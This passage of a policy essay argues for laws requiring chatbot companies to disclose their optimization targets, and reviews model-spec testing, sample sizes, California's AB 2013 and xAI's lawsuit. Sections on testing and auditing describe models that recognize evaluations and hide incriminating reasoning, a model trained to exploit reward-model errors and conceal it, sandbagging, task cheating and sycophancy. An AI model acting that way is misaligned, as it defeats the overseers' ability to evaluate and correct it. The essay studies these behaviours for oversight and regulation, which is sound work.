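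Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how often each situation comes up or how much it matters. The test also covers only simple, everyday requests, with longer conversations planned but not yet included. This gap is significant because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

### When the rule is at fault

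A low score can also mean that the rule is badly written. One of OpenAI's statements required the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but to offer only a disclaimer and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that the judges gave several models failing grades for explaining how to perform CPR, which someone trying to help an unconscious person needs to know.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The researchers checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five answers broke it in 1.1 percent of a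 random sample of requests, and in 5.1 percent of the requests on which the models disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them, though the models could also share a fault.

Zhang and colleagues' graders also had trouble agreeing. They were three models from different companies, and any two gave the same verdict on only 68 to 77 percent of the answers. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One grader accepted the outline because nothing in it was false, and another rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate, a disagreement that people could easily have too.

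If this kind of evidence is used to accuse a company of breaking its own rules, the company could fairly reply that another grader would have cleared it. Case-by-case notes like OpenAI's reduce the problem because they define in advance what counts as a violation. A checker should also publish the answers so that others can regrade them.

Researchers can look for contradictions in a specification without testing any model's behavior. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, divided the Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model search for pairs that no answer could satisfy at once. The model proposed 13 pairs, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user submits code containing a syntax error and asks only for explanatory comments, with nothing but code in the reply. One rule forbids changes the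 user didn't ask for, and another requires code that runs. Another conflict concerned sycophantic reassurance. Five is a small number for such a long document, but the search covered only direct contradictions between rules of equal rank, so it would miss vague rules that contradict nothing.

Xie and colleagues also point out that outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model. A model may break a current rule because it was trained on an earlier version. A company that publishes a specification should therefore have to state which version applies to each model. Otherwise, it can explain away almost any failure.

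Chan worries that pressure to show good test results could lead companies to word their rules more vaguely or drop the ones they expect to fail. A checker should keep the old versions and note what companies have removed.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a checker runs 300 independent tests and finds no violations. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when

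p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as high as about 1 percent. For a chatbot that has 10 million such conversations a day, that could mean 100,000 violations a day. A handy approximation for larger tests is 3 divided by the number of tests.

| Tests, all without a violation | Highest true rate at 95% confidence | Violations in 10 million conversations |
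|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6.3 million |
| 20 | 14% | 1.4 million |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

OpenAI's own test has fewer than three conversations per clause on average. Its overall score can show that one model follows the document better than another, but even a perfect result on the clause about flattery would be very weak evidence that the model avoids flattery. Guo and Wolfe accept this and call the test a "low-resolution view". Ahmed and colleagues used 20 messages per statement, which is better but still leaves a lot of uncertainty.

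Comparing two versions takes more tests. A checker needs about 2,300 conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of noticing that the violation rate has doubled from 1 to 2 percent. A rule that requires a notice whenever test results change by a set amount would have to require at least that many conversations or set a higher threshold.

The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent, but 300 rewordings of one question about a café are closer to a single test. It also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader catches only 70 percent of violations, 300 clean results are consistent with a true rate of up to 1.4 percent, instead of 1 percent.

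Readers can't do any of this unless the company publishes the number of test items. Requiring this would add little work for the company. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra left out the number of items in an internal test of how often the model makes things up.

### Models that recognize tests

A test is useful only if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use, and some models show signs of detecting when they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated assessment of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 included output suggesting that the model might be in a test, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but saw an urgent need to make its tests more realistic.

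The problem had grown by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to the AI news site Transformer, mentions of being evaluated were much more common in the model's written reasoning than in its predecessor's. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

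OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on alignment tests, but a revision six days after release added that observing no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI distinguishes reasoning about how a test will be graded from acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test, and only the latter makes a result misleading. But OpenAI measures both by reading the model's reasoning, and it also found that Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating, so the true rates may be higher than the measured ones.

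Most of this evidence comes from tests for dangerous or dishonest actions. It is an open question whether a model would flatter less when it detects a flattery test, but a checker should allow for the possibility.

The best way so far to keep a model from recognizing a test is to build the test from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write its own. Graders then count the bad answers. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labeled 5.4 percent of the real conversations and 5.1 percent of the replayed ones as tests. It labeled almost all of the traditional tests correctly, although the examples OpenAI names are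 coding benchmarks, which look nothing like a chat.

One strength of these forecasts is that they can be publicly shown to be wrong. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often the model would show each of 20 kinds of bad behavior, then compared them with its behavior in actual use. Across several models, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been forecast as 15. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of about ten.

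The method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, up to 50 bad answers could go unmeasured daily, so checkers also need tests aimed at rare, severe failures. A replay also covers only one answer at a time, while the harm from flattery may build up over weeks.

Outside auditors also face the problem that the conversations belong to the company. When OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough to notice a large change. Companies can also help by sharing materials other than conversations. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The auditor's score on a measure of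 how well tests pass for real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. How often the models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly, so an unrealistic test doesn't always give the wrong answer.

### Finding out what a model was trained for

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could uncover a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, which predict human ratings during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Its training material described 52 such errors, including a supposed preference for answers that recommend a movie. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

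Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI auditors. A single auditor solved it 13 percent of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many auditors raised the success rate to 42 percent. Tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data were key to solving it. The researchers had used this puzzle while developing the auditors, so these rates may not carry over to other models.

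Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public copy of the model and found it harder to audit by questioning. Two questioning methods that had drawn hints from the original in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of attempts drew almost none from the copy. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited the errors, but they don't know whether it would have led an audit team to the answer.

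*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger sample than a single planted objective. It includes 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, several of which would concern a chatbot regulator. An AI auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of its attempts. Its success rate rose to 58 percent with its best tool, which had another model generate many openings for the target to continue. On the models whose training made them hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22 percent.

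The auditor reliably found models that flattered users or tried to make them emotionally attached, because this showed up in ordinary answers. But it succeeded in only 17 of 64 attempts to catch models that deferred to mistaken users. When given transcripts from a second auditing program, which holds longer conversations, it succeeded in 41 but got worse at finding some other behaviors. Deferring to mistaken users is the more harmful kind of sycophancy, and a checker has to make mistakes on purpose to see it.

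A real audit might do better or worse than these rates. The auditor was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. But it could make ten guesses each time and needed only one to be right. Human auditors can fail too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that a team of specialists couldn't reliably identify models that were hiding their abilities.

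An audit of this kind can therefore show that a disclosure is incomplete, by finding a tendency the company didn't mention, but it can't show that a disclosure is complete or establish where a tendency came from. A model might flatter because of thumbs-up clicks, the tastes of paid raters, or the sample answers it learned to imitate.

To check the reward itself, an auditor has to see the company's records. If these include the separate scores for each answer as well as the total, the auditor can calculate the weights. In the earlier café example, the frank answer's total was 0.9 − 0.4w, where w is the weight on approval. If the company says that w is 0.3, the logged total should be 0.78. If the logged total is 0.70, w was actually 0.5. The same method works for a reward with more parts, but the auditor needs more answers.

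The auditor must then confirm that the logs belong to the model people are using, for example by comparing a digital fingerprint of the public model with that of the last copy saved in training. Chan describes a similar idea for system prompts, in which special hardware signs a record of the prompt in use so outsiders can confirm that it matches the published one. This may slow the service somewhat, but it would be worthwhile because a prompt can change overnight. An unauthorized change led xAI's Grok to make antisemitic comments in July 2025, and the risk framework the company published the following month described no measures to prevent another such change.

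Some facts about training leave no trace in the model. Shen and colleagues observe that querying a model can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data or what the data workers earned, and that a check may have to start with a complaint from a worker or a supplier. Workers and suppliers could also help check disclosures about optimization targets. Paid raters, for example, work from written instructions and would know if those instructions favored warmth over accuracy, which no one could establish by querying the model alone.

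### Why a version shipped

Suppose a company has two finished versions of its chatbot. The one it ships flatters more and brings more people back, but it is also better at coding and cheaper to run. An outsider with access to both could measure all four differences and still not know which of them led the company to choose that version. Likewise, only people who knew about the decision could explain why OpenAI didn't return to an even earlier version when it withdrew the April 2025 update.

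The best evidence is what the company wrote down at the time. A dashboard of return visits proves only that the company tracked them. A launch checklist that sets a minimum for return visits comes close to proving that they affected the decision to launch, and so do meeting minutes in which an executive overrules the testers because the return numbers look good.

Records of many launches reveal more than records of one. An auditor could pick out the launches where return visits favored one version and expert testers favored the other. If there were ten, and the company shipped the version with more return visits in nine, its claim to ignore return visits would be hard to believe. Choosing by coin toss would produce nine or more such results only about 1 percent of the time. The company might still have had another reason, such as cost, so the auditor would have to ask. This check works only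 if the company keeps the results for versions it rejected.

A sworn statement is useful where the records are ambiguous. It makes a named person responsible for a specific claim, which gives that person a reason to question the staff before signing. But an executive can honestly swear to something false if nobody has told them otherwise, and sworn statements deter lying only if there are penalties for false ones.

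Employees can contradict a company's disclosure, and much of what the public knows about chatbot targets has come from them. Chan proposes that companies disclose whether staff can blow the whistle on egregious violations of a model specification. For product metrics, that protection would have to extend to false statements about launches, which may not violate the specification. Documents are stronger evidence than recollections because few employees see a whole decision. A tester may know that colleagues objected to an update but not what executives weighed against those objections. Frances Haugen's copies of Facebook's documents, for instance, contained the actual point values.

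If nobody comes forward, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence. In discovery, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath, so the company can't choose which memos to show. But discovery is slow, it usually happens only after someone has been hurt, and a court may keep the documents sealed. Employees who expect lawyers to read their minutes may also make important decisions by phone, and sworn testimony may then be the only way to find out what they said.

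## Making the duty enforceable and lawful

Evidence that a company's disclosure is false is useful only if someone has the power to act on it under a law that the courts uphold. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, is a test of both conditions. It covers training data, but it applies to the same companies that a rule on optimization targets would, and one of them, xAI, is suing to block it.

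### What California asked for and what it received

AB 2013 covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California, whatever their size, and it reaches back to systems released since January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its own website. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists the twelve items that the summary has to cover:

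1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, in general ranges if necessary
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
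9. whether the developer cleaned or altered them, and why
10. the period of collection
11. the dates when the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

The law doesn't define "high-level summary", and the vagueness was a compromise. According to Shen and colleagues, an early version of the bill required "a description" of the datasets. Industry groups objected that this requirement was technically unworkable and would expose trade secrets, and a committee softened the wording.

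The companies took full advantage. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in one short document. It lists "publicly available data", data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and it gives the size as "trillions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). Google posted a similarly brief statement for everything from its advertising tools to Gemini, which admits that the datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic went through the items one by one and gave more detail. It uses a general-purpose web crawler, for example, and says personal information is only "incidentally" present in what it collects. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a specific dataset. xAI posted a summary too, despite its lawsuit, and it also names only broad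 groups of data, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The second item is the closest to a question about optimization targets, and the answers are discouraging. OpenAI wrote that the data helps its systems "enhance human creativity, advance scientific discovery and medical research". Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) says its datasets further a mission to build models that "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)". A drafter who asks companies what a model is for should expect more answers like these. Companies would find it harder to answer "What raised an answer's score in training?" with a mission statement.

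A standard form can also help. The EU has one for its training data summaries, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names the model, gives a version number and date, and states that Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model. California has no such form, so OpenAI could describe all its systems together, and readers can't tell which sentence applies to which model.

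### Three gaps, and the trouble with nutrition labels

Shen and colleagues sort the weaknesses of such laws into three gaps. One, the specification gap, is the mismatch between a law's goal and the information it requires. For instance, AB 2013's supporters talked about protecting copyright and personal information. But an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings would need to search the training data, and the law gives her only categories of data. A law against AI flattery that required only a model specification would have the same gap.

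The impact gap between disclosure and real change exists partly because all chatbots may share the same bad practice. If every chatbot that writes good news copy learned from copyrighted articles, a reader who objects has no alternative to switch to. The same is true for someone who dislikes flattery if every chatbot flatters.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires of companies and what anyone makes them do. Legislators like to compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, and Shen and colleagues think the comparison unintentionally points to weak enforcement. Two American agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture, share responsibility for food labels and define some claims differently. When the FDA tested random samples in 1994, 48 percent of the products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both agencies later stopped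 checking labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Shen and colleagues take these figures from the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling.

Consumers can't sue under the federal labeling laws, though some groups have used state law. Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal statute on false advertising, as the juice company POM Wonderful did when it took Coca-Cola to the Supreme Court over the labeling of a pomegranate drink. A rival chatbot company would have the expertise and the motive to expose a false disclosure. But the Lanham Act covers advertising and promotion, so the rival would have a stronger case if its competitor had repeated the claim in its marketing.

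AI disclosures should be easier to police than food labels in one respect, because there are only a handful of large chatbot companies, while food packages carry hundreds of thousands of claims. A small office could read every AI filing. Checking whether the filings are true would be harder than checking food labels, because most consumer protection agencies have few if any AI experts. Even the FDA, which has a staff of scientists, found checking labels too expensive.

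### What a breach costs

AB 2013 does not specify an enforcer or a penalty. California would probably enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3 percent is $300 million, or 120,000 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

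That comparison depends on how a court counts violations. If one missing summary is one violation, as it might be, the penalty would be less than the company pays its outside lawyers for an hour or two. If each of 10 million Californian users counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $25 billion, which no court would impose for one missing summary. A rule should therefore define a violation, for example as one model out of compliance for one day. The EU's high maximum doesn't show how readily the Commission will fine these developers, which it has had the power to do only since August 2026. California's SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk, falls between the two, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

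Private lawsuits would add little. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a person must have lost money because of the violation. If they win, they can get only an injunction or their money back. Someone who took bad advice from a free chatbot has no subscription fee to recover.

If the penalty is small, a developer may sensibly choose to stay silent. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer who discloses the use of copyrighted books invites a copyright suit, which could cost far more than ignoring AB 2013. Disclosing an optimization target carries a similar risk. Suppose a company believes that admitting it rewards user approval would raise its chance of losing a $10 million injury suit by one percentage point. The admission would have an expected cost of $100,000, which is forty times California's maximum penalty.

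### When a published target turns out to be false

The FTC can act against a false disclosure under existing law. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

If a company says it ignores return visits when it chooses between versions of its chatbot, and the minutes of a launch meeting disprove this, the FTC would have a good case without having to prove that the chatbot harmed anyone. Users had no reason to doubt the statement, and someone choosing a chatbot for advice might well have relied on it. The statement does have to be specific enough to disprove.

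Privacy policies are the obvious precedent. California has required commercial websites to post them since 2004, and the FTC treats breaking a promise in one as deception. In 2012 the FTC settled a case accusing Facebook of sharing information it had told users they could keep private. Facebook paid nothing then, because a first deception case usually ends in an order to stop. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order. H.R. 8094 would allow fines for a first offense by treating it as a breach of an FTC rule, for which fines can exceed $50,000 per violation.

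The FTC can also obtain the internal launch records that someone would need to contradict what a lab has published. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is not an accusation, and these investigations may have nothing to do with optimization targets.

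All this gives a company's lawyers good reason to prefer vague wording. If an engineer adds a signal to the reward and nobody tells the legal department, a precise statement can become false without anyone lying, while "We use a variety of signals to improve quality" stays true. California's privacy disclosures, which also had no standard format, came to be seen as "functionally useless", a phrase Shen and colleagues quote from Politico.

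Tougher penalties for false statements would give labs more reason to be vague if vague statements went unpunished. A rule would have to treat a vague answer as a failure to answer, and be more lenient toward a specific answer that was an honest mistake. SB 53 already makes allowance for honest mistakes. It bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

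### xAI's trade-secret claim

xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against the company while the case went on. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

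xAI argues that AB 2013 takes its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can count as property. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the outcome depends on whether the company could reasonably expect confidentiality under the law in force when it developed the information. AB 2013 reaches back to 2022, which helps xAI because nobody had warned developers then that they would have to publish anything. A rule on optimization targets could avoid the problem by covering only models released after it passes.

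According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, Bernal accepted that training data might in principle be a trade secret, but xAI hadn't shown that its own data was unusual. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* reports that the company offered no proof of unique datasets, particular sizes or proprietary processes that disclosure would ruin. It also reports that the judge noted xAI could sue for compensation later if the state did take something.

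The vague filings by OpenAI and Anthropic weaken xAI's case on this point. If California accepts them, a company can comply with the law while revealing very little, and xAI would have to explain why its own summary would reveal more. xAI argued in its September reply brief that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect.

That argument is weaker for a target as visible as thumbs-up clicks. But if a company rewarded its coding assistant according to whether users' programs still ran a month later, and nobody else had thought of that, just naming the target would give the idea away. A trade secret exemption like the one in SB 53 largely removes the constitutional objection, but it also gives a company with an embarrassing target a reason to claim that the target is a trade secret.

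### How courts test compelled speech

xAI's other main argument is that California is forcing it to speak. American courts treat a legal duty to publish information as a regulation of speech under the First Amendment, and Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the three tests they use. The test often decides the case.

| Test | Speech it applies to | What the state must show | Usual result |
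|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most speech that a law compels | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to serve it | Law fails |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Hard to predict |
| *Zauderer* review | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden | Law survives |

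Courts used to apply their easiest test to most laws requiring businesses to disclose facts. That changed after 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law on what crisis pregnancy centers had to tell their clients, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. The Ninth Circuit has since blocked one law requiring social media companies to report how they handle hate speech and misinformation, and another requiring online services to assess the risks their products pose to children. Courts have also rejected cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit allowed a city to require a notice about cell phone radiation, reasoning that it didn't make retailers take sides in a heated political dispute.

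In xAI's case, Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because people can use them to choose between AI models. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it for medical questions. He was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he used intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes the ruling at length.

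California won only narrowly. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the summaries, but he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim. Further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use, or that the law requires more than it needs to. The thin filings that weakened xAI's trade-secret claim could help the company here. If a summary can satisfy AB 2013 while giving consumers almost no information, the state will struggle to show that the law informs them.

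xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May that Bernal's ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California answered in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", a phrase from its brief in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Outside groups supported the state. One of them, the Knight Institute at Columbia University, argued that accurate information about commercial products should face only a relaxed test, according to Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*. The judges heard the case on November 18. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. It was a fair question about a law whose twelve items are only a minimum. The court had not ruled by November 28, and AB 2013 remains in force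 in the meantime.

### The climate ruling

On November 9, nine days before that hearing, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two other California disclosure laws. The case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is about greenhouse gases, but it is the best available guide to how the court might treat optimization targets. The first law, SB 253, requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report the emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. From 2027 it would also have covered their suppliers' and customers' emissions. The second, SB 261, requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report on the financial risks they face from climate change.

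The panel let California enforce the part about a company's own emissions and energy, but held that the rest was probably unconstitutional. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the panel treated a company's report on its own emissions as commercial speech, subject to intermediate scrutiny, because it is factual, concerns the company's own operations and matters to investors. The panel applied strict scrutiny to the reports on supplier emissions and on risk, and both failed. It described supplier emissions as "diffuse third-party conduct" too remote from investors' decisions, and said the risk reports require "subjective ideological assessments".

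According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the objection to the risk reports was that companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their plans. By contrast, a company's emissions last year are a matter of record.

Like Bernal's ruling, this one is preliminary, and a larger panel or the Supreme Court could change it. The district court must also decide whether SB 253 can stand without its section on suppliers. If it can't, the lawful part will fall too, which is a good reason to write a disclosure law so that each part can survive without the others.

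### Is an optimization target a fact?

The case for treating a target as a fact is strong when the question is narrow, such as whether thumbs-up clicks raised an answer's score in training. The company's code will show whether they did. Like last year's emissions, this is a fact about the company's past operations, and stating it doesn't require the company to predict anything or endorse a view. Bernal's reasoning about consumers also fits targets better than it fits training data. Someone who wants medical advice would find it more useful to know that a chatbot's developer rewarded answers users approved of than to know how many tokens the chatbot was trained on.

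A company could still credibly argue that its target is protected opinion. Training may combine dozens of signals, so saying what a model is "optimized for" means deciding which ones matter. In choosing what to reward, the company also expresses views about what makes a good answer, much as an editor does. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. An AI company could argue that its reward signal is an editorial policy, and that having to explain it to hostile officials would pressure the company to reward different answers.

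This argument is most convincing for political slant, the main concern of Burtell and Mahmood's proposal. A company that had to declare whether its model is politically neutral would be in much the same position as the social media companies that had to report on hate speech. Requiring the company to publish a document it already has would be legally safer, since the Ninth Circuit suggested in the social media case that a state may require companies to disclose their existing policies.

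The precedents suggest roughly how courts would treat different questions, though several of these are guesses.

| Question to the company | Closest precedent | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Did thumbs-up clicks raise an answer's score in training? | A company's own emissions | Fact |
| Did return visits help decide which version shipped? | A company's own emissions | Fact, with arguments over "help decide" |
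| What does your current model specification say? | Existing content moderation policies | Probably fact |
| Is your model politically neutral? | Reports on hate speech | Opinion |
| Could your target harm users? | Reports on climate risk and risks to children | Opinion |
| What did the developer of the model you license reward? | Suppliers' emissions | Somebody else's conduct |

The last row matters because many chatbots run on another company's model. A company that adds a system prompt to a licensed model can report its own prompt and product metrics, but it would have to guess at the reward signal. The duty to disclose each layer should fall on the company that controls it.

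Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. They also think courts may be more suspicious of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works. The disclosure "We train the model to get more thumbs-up clicks, which can make it too agreeable" is easier for users to act on than its first half alone, but the second half is a warning that a company could challenge. A state would have a better chance of defending that warning than the ones about acrylamide, because OpenAI has acknowledged that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

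### Proving that the law works without seeming to control speech

Under intermediate scrutiny, a state has to show that its law achieves something, so evidence about the effects of disclosure becomes part of the legal case. In the climate case, California cited studies finding that requiring companies to report their own emissions reduced those emissions by about 7 to 8 percent, and the panel gave these studies some weight. The panel rejected the state's claim that the law would prevent misleading speech, because California hadn't shown that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead people. One bad chatbot update in April 2025 probably wouldn't show a pattern either.

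No comparable study exists for optimization targets, so a state would have to rely on evidence about disclosure in water, food and pollution. That evidence mostly supports the view that disclosure changes what companies do, rather than that it helps their customers choose.

A state may openly use disclosure to try to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Using it to change chatbots is more awkward, because the company would be changing what its model says. xAI already argues that AB 2013 is an indirect attempt to influence the views its models express. Bernal disagreed, because nothing in the statute suggests it. xAI's evidence was a remark about biased data from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator. Bernal might have found the question harder if the bill's sponsor had made the remark. A sponsor who promises that disclosure will make chatbots less "woke", or even less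 flattering, gives companies evidence for xAI's argument.

The safer legal argument is therefore that the law informs consumers, though the evidence that it would change what they do is weaker. A state relying on this argument would benefit from testing its notice on users before passing the law, both to find wording they understand and to have evidence to show a judge.

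## Drafting a rule and measuring its effect

Instead of requiring disclosure, a legislator worried about flattering chatbots could ban a practice, require audits, or impose a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, argue that AI rules often fail because they aren't matched to the harm. For instance, making companies publish how much energy they used to train a model is a poor substitute for a carbon tax.

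### When another instrument would do better

A ban works better than disclosure when a practice would be unacceptable even if everyone knew about it. For example, banning chatbots from flirting with children would serve parents better than a form comparing how often each chatbot does it.

A duty of care suits harms that depend on circumstances no form could list in advance, such as a user mentioning suicide eighty messages into a conversation about homework. A court can ask what a careful company would have done. But companies may not learn what the duty requires until somebody has been hurt and a judge has ruled.

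Audits make sense when the evidence is confidential and users could do little with it. But they are expensive, and auditors make mistakes. Guha and colleagues cite the American board that inspects company audits, which expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of those it inspected in 2022. They also recommend a system for reporting harmful incidents, like the one the FDA runs for drugs. It could catch problems that nobody had thought to test for, but it would probably miss most flattery, because people who enjoy flattery don't report it.

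Disclosure is a better fit than a limit when people reasonably want different things and regulators don't know enough to set one. Both are true of ordinary flattery, since some users prefer it and nobody can say what rate is acceptable. A numerical limit could also backfire. American hiring guidance treats it as a warning sign if an employer selects one group at less than 80 percent of the rate of another. Companies commonly meet that figure by deleting data that correlates with race or sex, even if the data also helps predict job performance. A chatbot company could likewise meet a limit on flattery by training its model to disagree more, including with users who are right.

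Disclosure also needs readers who can use it. Guha and colleagues contrast two cases from finance. Hedge fund disclosures brought benefits without regulatory enforcement because the investors were sophisticated. International accounting standards brought benefits mainly in places that stepped up enforcement at the same time. Most chatbot users are more like the investors in the second case, so a sensible law would require disclosure for ordinary flattery, with an enforcer, and use a ban or a duty of care for the worst harms.

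### A weak clause and seven revisions

Suppose the first draft reads, "A covered developer must describe the model's objectives." A company could comply by saying that its objective is to help people reach their goals. The revisions below replace the draft's wording piece by piece.

1. "List every signal that raised or lowered an answer's score in training, and every product metric that helped decide which version shipped." The April 2025 ChatGPT update is the reason to ask for both, since both favored flattery. The cost is a long argument about definitions. When the American government told its agencies to list their uses of AI, Customs and Border Protection at first left out its face-scanning system.
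2. "Give each signal's share of influence on the score, as a range." In the café example, the names of the signals alone didn't settle which answer won. Ranges give competitors a little information, and companies will have to agree on a way to calculate them.
3. "Report each change to these answers, with its date, no later than the release." OpenAI didn't reveal its new reward signal until after it had withdrawn the update. Guha and colleagues warn that paperwork for every release can delay repairs, so a company that is restoring an earlier version should be able to do that first and file within three days.
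4. "State whether advertising or engagement revenue affected training or the choice of version." Sah and Loewenstein's advisers improved most when they could refuse a conflict, which is why the clause asks about a decision. The cost is more internal record-keeping, because a company can't answer honestly unless somebody has tracked who saw the revenue figures.
5. "Attach results for this version and the previous one on tests the regulator names, with the number of conversations, and list known problems you did not test." Facts about how a company built a model can mislead. Meta trained a model called Galactica on carefully selected scientific papers, and it still produced false science. But this is the most expensive revision, since each release needs thousands of graded conversations.
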